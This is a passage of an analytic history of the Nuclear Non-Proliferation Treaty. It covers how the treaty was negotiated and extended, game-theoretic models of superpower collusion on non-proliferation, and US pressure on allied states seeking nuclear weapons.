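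Both superpowers said they hoped the treaty would lead to disarmament, but they refused to tie the treaty to any particular step. Sweden publicly called for parallel talks on a full test ban and an end to the production of bomb material, though its diplomats privately told the Americans that these need not be conditions. Mexico then wrote the first draft of a disarmament article, and Sweden proposed strengthening it by adding an explicit reference to "nuclear disarmament", according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*. The Mexican draft placed the duty on the nuclear-weapon states alone and listed specific goals, including a test ban and the elimination of stockpiles. The final Article VI places the duty on every party and omits the list. Romania, a Warsaw Pact member that often defied Moscow, wanted the nuclear powers to commit to specific measures and the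 parties to hold a review after five years, but it got only the review, with no timetable for the measures. Gibbons (2021) describes the article as a "watered down" response.

Mexico's position helps explain why the others did not hold out for more. In *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*, Rodriguez uses the foreign ministry's archive to show that Alfonso García Robles, who led Mexico's disarmament diplomacy, wanted more ambitious goals in the text but opposed making the treaty wait for concrete steps. The Cuban missile crisis had shown his government how exposed Mexico was to a war between the superpowers, and a state that wanted the treaty for its own safety could not easily threaten to let it fail.

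Other governments had more influence over how long the treaty would last. This was the clearest case in which they changed the text against the wishes of both Washington and Moscow. Italy and Japan suggested that a party should be free to leave if nuclear disarmament had not progressed within five years. Dean Rusk told the Italian ambassador in February 1967 that Moscow would never accept this, and remarked that Italy seemed to be rejecting the whole idea of non-proliferation. Foster offered a review conference after five years instead. The Soviet Union, which had thought a review unnecessary, agreed to one in return for an American concession on the rules for amendments. Switzerland was still arguing in November 1967 that states without the bomb could not take responsibility for "tying their hands indefinitely". According to Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*,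 enough governments agreed, including Italy and West Germany, to make the superpowers give up a permanent treaty and accept 25 years.

Peaceful uses of nuclear technology caused less trouble. West German officials feared that countries without weapons programmes would miss the commercial by-products of such programmes, and the Americans replied that there had been few. Italy asked whether it could still help build a European uranium-separation plant and receive fuel for a nuclear-powered warship, and the Americans said yes to both. The article that the superpowers agreed in May 1967 mentioned only an exchange of information, while the final Article IV also covers equipment and materials and obliges the parties to facilitate the exchange. A telegram in the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments* records that Mexico wanted states without the bomb to receive the benefits of peaceful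 nuclear explosions through an international body and at the lowest possible charge. Engineers then hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours. Mexico's request became Article V, which no state has ever used.

In August 1967 Amintore Fanfani, the Italian foreign minister, proposed that the nuclear powers sell nuclear material for peaceful purposes below the market price and pay part of the proceeds into a UN fund for developing countries. The Americans thought this was too much to pay for other countries' signatures, and the Soviets also disliked it. Many governments also thought it unfair that the treaty exempted the nuclear powers' civilian plants from inspection, and Canada was especially concerned. Washington asked Britain to join it in voluntarily opening such plants to inspectors, but Moscow refused to admit them at all.

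The hardest refusals to overcome concerned security. The Acronym Institute explains that states renouncing the bomb wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to attack them, and to help them if another state attacked them with nuclear weapons. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered the first promise only to states with no nuclear weapons on their soil. That would have excluded West Germany, and Washington rejected it. On the second promise, Moscow gave India a draft declaration in February 1967 stating that a nuclear attack on a state without the bomb would create a "qualitatively new situation" requiring the Security Council to act. Rusk objected that such a commitment might bring the United States into conflict with the Soviet Union, for example if Moscow backed China against India, and he did not want to risk nuclear war to get India's signature. Andrei Gromyko, by then Soviet foreign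 minister, answered that the text added nothing to existing duties under the UN Charter, which also made it a weak guarantee. The Security Council resolution of June 1968 promised immediate action by the Council, where any nuclear power with a seat could veto that action.

### Collusion or compromise?

The historian Roland Popp describes the path to the treaty as "from superpower collusion to global compromise" in a chapter of *Negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Popp, Horovitz and Wenger, 2017). He sees the talks as mainly a matter between the superpowers, tied to the Cold War in Europe, that became a worldwide bargain only towards the end. The record of the talks in 1966 and 1967 leaves little doubt that the superpowers colluded.

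The states without the bomb never united against the superpowers. In 1966 Pakistan proposed a conference of non-nuclear states to discuss security guarantees and peaceful nuclear explosions. Both superpowers abstained because they feared it would interfere with their talks. Another 57 states also abstained, and India cast the only vote against. The conference did not meet until August 1968, when the treaty was already open for signature.

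How much of a compromise followed is less certain. In *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), Eliza Gheorghe reviews recent research and finds Dane Swango's work on Article IV persuasive. Swango argues that the article was hardly a concession, because the United States continued its existing policy of deciding nuclear assistance case by case according to its broader interests. The British records in *Selected key documents from UK state papers* show that negotiators were preoccupied with NATO's nuclear sharing and with inspections, and paid little attention to Articles IV and VI. They would probably have paid more if they had expected these articles to require them to give up much.

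A clause that demands little when a treaty is signed can still become useful later. The most intense debate at the 1980 review conference concerned Article VI, and most participants held that the nuclear powers had not done enough to fulfil it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. Jonathan Hunt's dissertation, *Into the bargain*, attributes more influence to the non-nuclear states than Swango's argument would. Hunt holds that superpower cooperation was necessary but insufficient, and that the need for an international consensus allowed other states to write their preferences into the text. The drafts support him on the treaty's length. On disarmament and security, the superpowers kept nearly everything they cared about, so the treaty can be called a compromise only if promises without deadlines count as concessions.

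### Three reasons to sign

Poland signed the treaty on the first day. It feared a German bomb, and West Germany did not yet recognise its western border. In September 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept IAEA safeguards if West Germany did the same. The common-security account predicts this kind of exchange, but the offer is weaker evidence for that account than it looks. Poland was giving up little because it had no independent route to the bomb, and Moscow, which supported the offer, had its own interest in embarrassing Bonn.

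Japan had the industry to build a bomb, and China's nuclear test in October 1964 gave it a reason to. But Japan also had an American guarantee, which Lyndon Johnson publicly reaffirmed when Prime Minister Satō Eisaku visited Washington in January 1965, saying the United States would defend Japan against any armed attack. Japan still hesitated over the treaty, signing in February 1970 and ratifying only in 1976. Its restraint therefore owed at least as much to the alliance as to the treaty. Francis Gavin points out that a patron extending such protection needs more nuclear forces, not fewer. The guarantee made it easier for Japan to sign, but it also gave Washington a reason not to disarm.

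West Germany signed after years of pressure from both superpowers and a change of government. It depended on American troops, and Moscow treated the treaty as a test of West German intentions. Bonn asked Washington for a clause against nuclear blackmail, a secret written understanding on fuel supplies, and a rule that the treaty would take effect only after most of the 50 countries with reactors had ratified it. The Americans opposed the blackmail clause and refused the other two requests, though they promised fuel under safeguards. Kiesinger's government never signed, but Willy Brandt's did in November 1969, a few weeks after taking office, because Brandt wanted better relations with the East.

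### Three refusals

In a note to a conference at the University of Notre Dame in March 1967, the French embassy in Washington argued that the draft treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest of the non-nuclear nations" (quoted in New Left Review). France's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, agreed that it would be dangerous for more countries to make the bomb. But he said the treaty would stop states that mostly could not build one anyway, while those that had it could go on producing more. He called this "a strengthening of the monopolies of the great powers".

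The French argument about states that could not build a bomb is strong, and it reduces the value of many signatures as evidence. But France was hardly speaking for the excluded states. Charles de Gaulle objected to a monopoly of two powers, but a history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2018) records that he considered the Geneva committee a propaganda exercise and wanted direct negotiations among the five nuclear powers instead.

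China had made clear by September 1963 that it would sign no non-proliferation agreement. It presented its first nuclear test as a blow against the monopoly of the nuclear powers, and later denounced the treaty as a fraud by which Washington and Moscow meant to preserve that monopoly. After the test it proposed a world summit on complete nuclear disarmament and a ban on using nuclear weapons, which Rusk called a "smokescreen". When the Americans later offered to join an exploratory group on a world disarmament conference, China declined, citing the Vietnam War. Beijing was still distrustful in September 1975, when, according to Romanian minutes found by Gheorghe, Vice-Premier Ji Dengkui cited Henry Kissinger as his authority for the view that Washington regarded treaties as paper it could tear up at any time.

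India's objections concerned security as well as principle. American officials described India as having "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962. In 1965 India and seven other non-aligned states sponsored a General Assembly resolution calling for an acceptable balance of obligations between states with and without the bomb. The 1967 treaty drafts fell well short of that. Indian officials told the Americans that ending the production of bomb material was crucial, and that the nuclear powers should agree to do so if other states had to give up peaceful nuclear explosives.

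A binding guarantee might not have been enough to change India's mind. By the spring of 1967, Washington was receiving reports that India was treating guarantees and the treaty as separate questions. India's demand about peaceful explosives also weakened its case, since any such device can serve as a bomb. India later described its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion. Brazil made a similar demand, and both Brazil and Argentina stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s.

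After India's weapons tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He asked why deterrence should not work in India if it worked in the West. The title is accurate in that Article IX creates a hierarchy, recognizing as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. But Singh wanted India to be accepted among the armed states, which the United States partly granted in its 2005–08 nuclear deal with India. The phrase means something different for a country such as Mexico, which wanted to end the hierarchy by having all the armed states disarm.

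### How the treaty became permanent

The 25-year term ran out in 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. As Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland recount, the United States wanted an indefinite, unconditional extension. Nigeria proposed a single fixed term, Venezuela five years, and Indonesia rolling periods of 25 years. Indonesia argued that a permanent treaty would forever divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots.

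Extending the treaty required a majority of all the parties, whether or not they attended. Only 84 of 140 had come to the 1990 conference, and with that turnout 14 dissenters could have blocked a decision. The United States therefore worked to raise attendance. It had the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states keep missions, and encouraged more states to join the treaty. Several Pacific microstates joined so that they could vote, and the U.S. Department of Energy paid for a delegate from Palau to fly in. 174 states took part.

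American officials also lobbied individual governments. Bill Clinton sent what the *New York Times* called "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico. Shortly before the conference, the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, brought up the American aid package that had just rescued the Mexican economy. Other countries heard hints that their vote could affect nuclear cooperation and perhaps wider economic dealings. Venezuela dropped its opposition, and its ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned in protest. Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, said that the extension's supporters had looked for persuadable members of the Non-Aligned Movement and then tried to "undermine and isolate the critics". The United States also maintained that the treaty would continue even if the conference failed to agree. In that case, a state that held out would have displeased the United States and gained nothing.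 Once it was clear that Washington would win a vote, the remaining opponents let the extension pass by consensus.

In exchange, the non-aligned states received three concessions, none of which bound the nuclear powers. Review conferences gained a stronger mandate and three preparatory meetings each. A statement of principles called for a test-ban treaty, a ban on producing bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. A resolution sought by Arab governments urged a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which mainly meant pressure on Israel, a state outside the treaty.

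Some scholars nevertheless regard the package as a genuine compromise. The political scientist Michal Onderco gives more weight to the network of allies that lobbied for the extension. Craig and his co-authors accept that the network mattered but consider it a product of American dominance after the Cold War. They also argue that if Washington had valued non-proliferation as a public good, it could have secured the extension easily by recommitting to disarmament. That argument is only partly convincing. A government that feared proliferation would also have avoided making the treaty's survival depend on a condition that might never be met, though that fear does not explain why the separate disarmament pledges had to be so weak.

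Westdal thought it "simplistic" to attribute the result to a power play by the nuclear states, but his country had campaigned for the extension, so he was badly placed to feel the pressure. The amount of coercion in the regime as a whole is still disputed. A reviewer in an H-Diplo roundtable (2024) thinks that Gibbons, in her book on American leadership of the regime, plays down the role of coercion, especially in 1995.

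### What the consent is worth as evidence

The consensus of 1995 cannot by itself support the common-security account, because states voting under threat may not vote according to their beliefs. Not all the accessions of the 1990s can support it either. The Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales attributed his country's decision to join partly to "strong pressure" from Washington and to the emergence of a single dominant power.

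The earlier signatures are better evidence because non-aligned governments could still play one superpower off against the other. Well over 100 states joined within about a dozen years of the treaty's adoption, including Canada, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Japan and Australia, which all had the means to consider building a bomb. Some had been reluctant. Italy complained of "second-class status", and Australia worried that security in the western Pacific might worsen. They joined once they had an exit clause and a date for reconsidering the treaty, which suggests that they wanted the restraint but did not fully trust it to last.

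In the 1995 dispute, Mexico and Indonesia wanted to keep some leverage over the states that already had nuclear weapons, not to gain the right to build their own. American pressure deprived them of that leverage. On this evidence, many governments believed they were safer with fewer nuclear powers, as the common-security account holds, but the terms they accepted reflected the balance of power, as the cartel account would predict. The superpowers could not impose a permanent treaty in 1968, but the United States was able to obtain one in 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

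Resentment of the treaty's inequality has so far not driven members out as American dominance has declined, which suggests that pressure alone did not hold them in. Horovitz and Schneider (2026), in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, judge that the inequality polarises debate among the parties but does not threaten the treaty's survival. They see a greater danger in Russian and Chinese revisionism combined with a United States less willing to lead.

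## How can two rivals run a common policy of denial?

The United States and the Soviet Union enforced the NPT while they competed for allies around the world. Each had a reason to leave the enforcement to the other. Threatening a client that wants the bomb takes resources and makes enemies, and a rival can benefit by offering that client protection. Coe and Vaynman built their model to explain why the superpowers cooperated anyway. Verdier, writing seven years earlier, assumed this cooperation and worked out which mix of rewards and threats would bring other states into the treaty.

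### Coe and Vaynman's model

The model has two superpowers that already own nuclear weapons and a larger number of states that must decide whether to build them. As in the combined account, most of these states will go without the bomb if others do, and a few want it regardless. The superpowers can coerce a state into going without, but doing so also hurts them each time.

Under these conditions, the treaty could not survive as a pure bargain, in which every state abstains because the others do, or as a pure cartel. The few determined states would break the bargain, and the superpowers lacked the resources to coerce every state. Coe and Vaynman argue that consent and coercion make each other workable, because consent leaves fewer states to coerce and coercion gives the willing states a reason to keep complying. Hal Brands, a historian who reviewed the paper for Maddux and Macdonald's forum,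 considers the reassurance that coercion provides crucial, since a government gives up the bomb more easily if it expects the great powers to stop its peers from gaining an advantage.

Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" rather than "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and sometimes disguised it, and because it left certain other states worse off.

### A worked example

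The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Coe and Vaynman's paper. Suppose ten states could build a bomb. Eight moderate states value it at 4, and two determined states value it at 12. Each state loses 1 for every other state that arms, and each expects the rest to follow if it arms first.

When nobody has the bomb, every state scores 0. A moderate state that armed would gain 4 but lose 9 once the others followed, for a net score of −5, so it abstains. It does so only because it expects the others to follow, since a state that could arm alone would keep the full 4. A determined state gains 12 and loses 9, for a net score of 3 even after everyone has followed, so it arms.

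Each moderate state now faces two nuclear powers and scores −2 if it continues to abstain. If it still valued the bomb at 4, it would keep abstaining, since arming would score 4 − 9 = −5. But a bomb is worth more to a state that has armed neighbours to deter. If its value rises to 10, arming scores 10 − 9 = 1, and the moderate states arm as well.

The additional 6 in that final score of 1 is protection against a danger that did not exist before, so the score does not mean that the moderate states have gained from the spread of nuclear weapons. The choice is the same if the bomb's value stays at 4 and an unarmed state loses 6 for being exposed. Abstaining then scores −8 and arming scores −5, so the state still arms, but it ends up worse off than at the start, when it scored 0.

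Now suppose that coercing one state takes 4 units of resources and that each superpower has 6. Coercing all ten states would take 40 units, far more than the superpowers' combined 12. Coercing only the two determined states takes 8, which the superpowers can supply together but not alone. The moderate states then have no new nuclear powers to fear and abstain without any pressure. Together, the superpowers could coerce three determined states but not four.

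The superpowers' reason to use coercion depends a lot on how far the bomb's value rises when other states arm. In the example, a moderate state arms only if the bomb is worth more than 7 to it, because seven other moderate states would follow. If two new nuclear powers raised the value only from 4 to 6, the moderate states would remain unarmed, and the superpowers would have less reason to coerce.

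According to Verdier, Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told American officials in 1963 that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons quickly and did not want to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Erlander may have been trying to influence American policy, so his statement is limited evidence of what Sweden would have done.

In a broader test, Kaplow (2014) argues that if members comply because others do, a regime's record of past violations should affect later compliance, and he finds strong support for this in data on violations of the non-proliferation regime. His result fits the mechanism in Coe and Vaynman's model, but it does not establish that a few violations would lead many states to rush to build nuclear weapons, since compliance can weaken for years without collapsing.

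### Why each superpower needs the other

Coe and Vaynman give two reasons for the superpowers to act together. The simpler one is that neither can afford the policy alone. In the example, the superpowers must pay a total of 8, and neither can pay more than 6. They could pay 4 each, or one could pay 6 and the other 2. Each would prefer to pay 2, so even two governments with the same goal can disagree about how to split the cost.

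The other reason is fear of exploitation. Suppose Washington pressed an ally to close a weapons programme and Moscow did not. Moscow could win the ally over by offering it fuel or military protection. The ally could then hold out for longer, which might raise the effort needed to coerce it from 4 to 7, more than either superpower can manage alone. Expecting this, Washington might not press the ally at all, and Moscow would face the same problem with its own clients. Each superpower therefore needs the other to turn away states seeking a new protector.

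Research on nuclear trade and on membership of the "nuclear club" describes how competition between states can undermine a policy of denial. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) divides states into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", which try to block sales. It argues that more suppliers enter the market and compete harder when no cartel regulates transfers, and it credits the United States and the Soviet Union with having held that competition back. *Competition, Collusion, and Inclusion* (Bustamante 2024) argues that outsiders find it easier to enter an elite club of states when its members compete, and harder when they collude. A member may even sponsor an outsider, and oppose members who want to exclude it, if it expects the newcomer to strengthen the sponsor's position.

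West Germany helps explain why the superpowers resisted this temptation. Moscow feared a West German bomb more than any other, and Washington, whose troops defended the country, had by far the most influence over its government. The United States could therefore offer the Soviet Union a West Germany without nuclear weapons, which Soviet pressure alone could not secure. The two superpowers also expected to keep dealing with each other. If Moscow had sheltered an American client with a weapons programme, Washington could have sheltered the next Soviet client that had one.

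### The evidence for collusion

Coe and Vaynman document collusion in the negotiation and enforcement of the NPT. They also compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and report that it supports their theory's predictions. They infer from this that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier findings.

Leopoldo Nuti, in his review for Maddux and Macdonald's forum, identifies three kinds of behaviour in their evidence. The superpowers responded to suspicious nuclear activity in other states, pressed non-nuclear states to accept the regime, and avoided giving "assistance, reassurance, or any support" to states that wanted the bomb. The last is the most informative, because a superpower that turns away a possible client gives up an advantage. Nuti disputes their explanation of how collusion began but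 accepts that the evidence of collusion is abundant.

Similar reactions do not prove that two governments coordinated. Washington and Moscow each had its own reasons to oppose a bomb in a given country, and might have opposed it without consulting the other. The non-proliferation regime has few formal enforcement measures, so states choose for themselves which violators to punish. Kaplow (2015) argues that they look for signs of what a violator wants, such as which other non-proliferation agreements it has joined, and use these to judge whether punishment would change its behaviour and how much harm the violation would do if it continued. Two rivals that read the same signs could punish the same states without agreeing to do so. Records of private coordination are therefore better evidence of collusion than a count of matching reactions.

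A data set of states that stayed out of the treaty or cheated also leaves out the most successful threats. A government that gives in early, before refusing to join or breaking a rule, looks like a willing member. If many governments did this, coercion was more common, and voluntary compliance rarer, than the data suggest. That would weaken an important part of the theory, because the superpowers can sustain enforcement only if most states need none.

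Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman divide states into nuclear and non-nuclear, which overlooks states in between, such as those that could build a bomb quickly but have not done so. He also thinks they pay too little attention to changes over time. Both superpowers pressed some states and treated others with what he calls "benign neglect", and their attitude to the same country could change.

His best example is India's nuclear test of 1974, which the Soviet Union did not criticise. By then West Germany had signed the NPT, and India was useful to Moscow as a counterweight to China. Under a common policy of denial, the Soviet Union should have put pressure on India. Coe and Vaynman could reply that there is no point in coercing a state that has already succeeded. But Moscow had a strategic reason to stay silent whether or not pressure would have worked.

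Elisabeth Roehrlich asks how earlier superpower cooperation, such as the creation of the IAEA and the partial test ban, fits Coe and Vaynman's account of a change in the 1960s. That cooperation shows that the rivals could agree on nuclear matters. But neither agreement obliged a superpower to coerce one of its own allies, so we can infer little from them about whether the rivals were ready to enforce a general ban.

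### Verdier's model: treaty, side payments and exclusion

Verdier begins with pairs of local rivals. Building a bomb costs a state *c*. If only one state in a pair arms, it gains influence worth *z* over its neighbour, which loses the same amount, so the armed state scores *z* − *c* and its neighbour scores −*z*. If both arm, their influence cancels out and each scores −*c*. If neither arms, both score 0.

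If *z* is 10 and *c* is 4, for example, a state that arms alone gets 6 and its rival gets −10, while each gets −4 if both arm. Arming improves a state's score by 6 whatever its rival does. The pair faces a prisoner's dilemma whenever *z* is larger than *c*. A state also gives up more by complying when *z* is larger, so states with bitter rivals give up the most.

The nuclear powers offer each state a contract with three parts:

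- a reward *a* for agreeing to go without nuclear weapons;
- a sanction *d* for refusing to join;
- a sanction *s* for joining and then being caught cheating.

A state joins and complies only if the reward and the sanction for refusal together at least equal its gain from arming (*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*). With the values above, they must total at least 6. The nuclear powers can offer a reward of 6, threaten a sanction of 6, or use a mix of both that adds up to 6.

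Members must also have a reason not to cheat. A member that cheats escapes detection and keeps the reward with probability *q*; otherwise it loses the reward and suffers the sanction. Under these payoffs, a member whose rival complies does at least as well by complying too if (1 − *q*)(*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*. If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the reward and the sanction must total at least 12. If they catch all of it, 6 is enough. Better inspection therefore reduces the total reward and sanction needed to secure compliance.

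Verdier also assumes that the nuclear powers lose something by making a threat, even if they never carry it out. Otherwise they could get other states to obey just by threatening ruin. The loss represents what they give up to make the threat credible, often by imposing expensive sanctions early on.

Making every state the same offer would take the nuclear powers less negotiation than arranging separate deals. But a single offer has to satisfy the state with the most to lose from complying, so it gives most others more than they need. Separate deals avoid this excess. Verdier finds that the best policy combines the two approaches. States with little to lose from complying join on the treaty's terms alone, and those with somewhat more to lose also receive bilateral rewards or threats. States with the most to lose stay out, and the nuclear powers punish them for it.

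Verdier counts Sweden among the states that joined on the treaty's terms, along with countries such as Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, which were at peace with their neighbours and wanted American fuel for research reactors. The penalty for staying out was weak at first, because a non-member could still buy nuclear material if it accepted inspection of only the plant that used it. The United States and the Soviet Union, which supplied nearly all nuclear fuel until 1977, closed this loophole by requiring buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

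Verdier's middle group consists largely of allies. Norway ruled out nuclear weapons in 1954 as a member of NATO, while neutral Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972. When South Korea announced that it would buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States blocked the purchase by threatening to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promising to keep its forces in the country. The third group contains states that joined the treaty late, such as Brazil and Argentina, and the three that never joined.

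These examples alone are not enough to support the argument, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a state that joined quickly must have had a low compliance cost. Verdier therefore also tests the model on membership data and reports a statistical relation between a country's compliance cost, the bilateral rewards and threats it received, and its decision to join.

The assumption that everyone knows how much each state gives up by complying is harder to defend, because a government that expects a side payment has a reason to exaggerate its interest in the bomb. American officials faced this problem when West Germany asked for a share in a NATO force. They would offer too much if they overestimated its interest in the bomb and risk a refusal if they underestimated it.

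Verdier's middle group, which includes most of NATO and the Soviet bloc, also raises a difficulty for Coe and Vaynman. If all these states needed special rewards or threats, fewer complied freely than the combined account suggests. But the superpowers had promised to defend most of these allies before the treaty existed and had other reasons to keep the promise. Using those guarantees for non-proliferation probably added little to the superpowers' burden, and that added burden determines whether they can sustain enforcement.

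### One superpower, or three

Coe and Vaynman designed their model for a world with two superpowers. In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, Julia Macdonald asks how it would apply after the Cold War, when the United States had to bear more of the burden, and whether China would share the Soviet Union's interest in collusion. Verdier instead treats the nuclear powers, however many there are, as a single player, and attributes their unity to repeated dealings that he does not model. This assumption holds automatically for a lone superpower but requires two or three to work together.

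In the worked example, coercing one determined state takes 4 units of resources, and each superpower has 6. Suppose, again for illustration, that coercion takes 7 units if another great power shelters the target, and only 3 if the target has no other great power to turn to.

| Situation | Cost of coercing both determined states | Enforcers' budget | Can they afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two superpowers, both enforce | 8 | 12 | Yes |
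| Two superpowers, one enforces and the other stands aside | 8 | 6 | No |
| One superpower, no alternative protector | 6 | 6 | Only just |
| Three superpowers, two enforce and the third stands aside | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| Three superpowers, two enforce and the third shelters the targets | 14 | 12 | No |

A lone superpower has no equal rival to exploit its efforts, and the states it targets have fewer other powers to turn to. The permanent extension of the NPT in 1995 is consistent with this. But the lone superpower must carry the whole burden, and the inducements its former rival used to offer may stop. Verdier argues that the declining credibility of Soviet security assurances in the late 1980s, and Russia's withdrawal of its guarantees in 1991, led North Korea, Iraq and Iran to speed up their nuclear programmes. This is plausible for North Korea, a Soviet ally, but it fits Iran poorly, because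 Iran's revolutionary government had not relied on Soviet protection.

A weaker rival can also remain a competitor. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* traces how Russia overtook the United States as a supplier of civil nuclear technology after the Cold War. It attributes this partly to the greater pressure on Russia to compete for influence through exports in a world with one superpower. Selling a reactor under safeguards is very different from helping a state build a bomb, but a customer with a second supplier has less to fear from an American threat to cut off fuel, so it is harder to coerce. Anderson and colleagues argue that American non-proliferation policy has become less effective, and this loss of leverage may be part of the reason.

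With three superpowers, each could carry a lighter burden if all took part, but each could also hope that the other two would carry it alone. In the example, two can succeed without the third if it stands aside, but they fail if it protects the states they are trying to coerce. Gheorghe warns that the conditions for restraining competition among suppliers may be eroding.

The Quincy Institute's brief foresees a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China, but argues that nuclear cooperation would serve the strategic interests of all three. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, draws on three historical cases and a review of international relations research. He calls the near-term prospects for American cooperation with Russia or China on reducing nuclear risk "very dim", though he sees no reason to assume they will stay so. The two judgements are compatible,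 because each government can benefit from a common policy and still prefer to leave the burden to the others. The Russian and Chinese votes against referring Iran to the Security Council suggest that Washington cannot count on either government to join in pressing Iran, although the votes did not help Iran build a weapon.

China has an interest in American enforcement, much as the Soviet Union had an interest in the United States keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea are nearby, rely on the United States for protection, and could build nuclear weapons that China would have reason to fear. The United States can therefore offer China their continued restraint. But China has less reason to make concessions in return if it expects the United States to keep its allies from arming anyway.

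## Were friends and rivals held to the same rules?

If the United States mainly wanted to restrain its enemies, the NPT was a poor way to do it. The Soviet Union co-wrote the treaty and kept its whole arsenal, while much of the later American pressure fell on governments the United States protected. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, examined nine allied or non-aligned states that sought nuclear weapons after 1964 and found that Washington opposed all nine. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss the finding in a roundtable on his book *Stopping the Bomb*.

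A cartel of the two superpowers could have behaved the same way. Andrew Coe explains in the roundtable why a self-interested superpower would refuse the bomb even to an ally. If Washington let its allies build the bomb, Moscow would let its own do the same. Neither side would gain much over the other, and both would lose influence over states that no longer depended on them. Kennedy, for example, worried that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons. Moscow also restrained its clients. In 1985 it made North Korea join the NPT before agreeing to supply power reactors.

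Opposing a friend's weapons programme is easier than paying to stop it, however. The cases differ in how much Washington was willing to lose.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan began work towards a bomb after China's test in 1964. It joined the NPT, but it also bought a Canadian research reactor well suited to producing plutonium and built a small laboratory that could separate the plutonium from used fuel. In 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was secretly separating plutonium. They warned that this would endanger civil nuclear cooperation, which Taiwan needed because the power stations it was building depended on American fuel. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that September to stop all such work. Washington then demanded that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory, and Taiwan did, but it continued some weapons research. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the nuclear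 institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

Taiwan had little room to refuse US pressure to stop pursuing the bomb. It had lost its UN seat in 1971, it had no other protector, and Washington was preparing to recognise Beijing. The pressure also benefited China, the country Taiwan wanted the bomb to counter. If Washington had cared only about weakening its rivals, it would have had a reason to let Taiwan continue.

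South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began seeking nuclear weapons in the early 1970s. The United States had withdrawn a division from his country, was leaving Vietnam and had opened relations with China, so he had reason to doubt that it would protect South Korea. By 1975 US officials had concluded that he was trying to build a bomb. They feared that Japan would react, and that the Soviet Union or China might promise North Korea nuclear support in a war.

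Besides threatening South Korea's reactor project, Washington made Export-Import Bank loans for the country's nuclear industry depend on its ratifying the NPT, and threatened to cut military aid worth $225 million a year. It avoided criticising Seoul officially, but consulted possible suppliers and leaked its suspicions to newspapers. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, suspended talks on the French plutonium plant in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December.

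Both programmes could have set off an arms race in a region where American and Chinese troops had fought in the Korean War, so the common-security account explains the pressure well. An American interest in keeping clients dependent explains it too. Both governments relied on Washington for nearly everything, so the United States could safely threaten them. Israel and Pakistan are better tests, because the United States had more to lose by pressing them.

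### Israel, Pakistan and South Africa

American intelligence estimated in 1961 that Israel could have a nuclear weapon by 1966 or 1967, and by 1969 Washington had concluded it had one. Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, thought no Israeli prime minister could give the weapon up and the United States could not force one to. He wanted to keep the weapon secret, and wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". His staff feared Arab governments would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and the State Department expected an open Israeli bomb to make other countries capable of building one less likely to sign the NPT.

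Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding in September 1969. Neither government published a text, but later memoranda indicate its main terms. Israel would not test nuclear weapons or announce that it had them, and the United States would probably stop pressing it to join the treaty.

The United States relaxed its enforcement against Pakistan when it needed Pakistan's help. Jimmy Carter cut off most aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for supplying the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted by Hal Brands in Maddux and Macdonald's forum). In 1981 Congress suspended the law that had stopped the aid, and the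 Reagan administration put together a $3.2 billion aid package.

A 1985 law required the US president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so until 1989, although this was becoming hard to reconcile with the evidence. Bush refused in October 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, and aid stopped.

South Africa's white-minority government was anti-communist but a growing embarrassment to the West. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that it had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, several Western governments joined in the pressure, and South Africa abandoned its preparations. The two superpowers had again worked together, but they had stopped only the test. South Africa then secretly built six bombs, dismantled them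 around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991.

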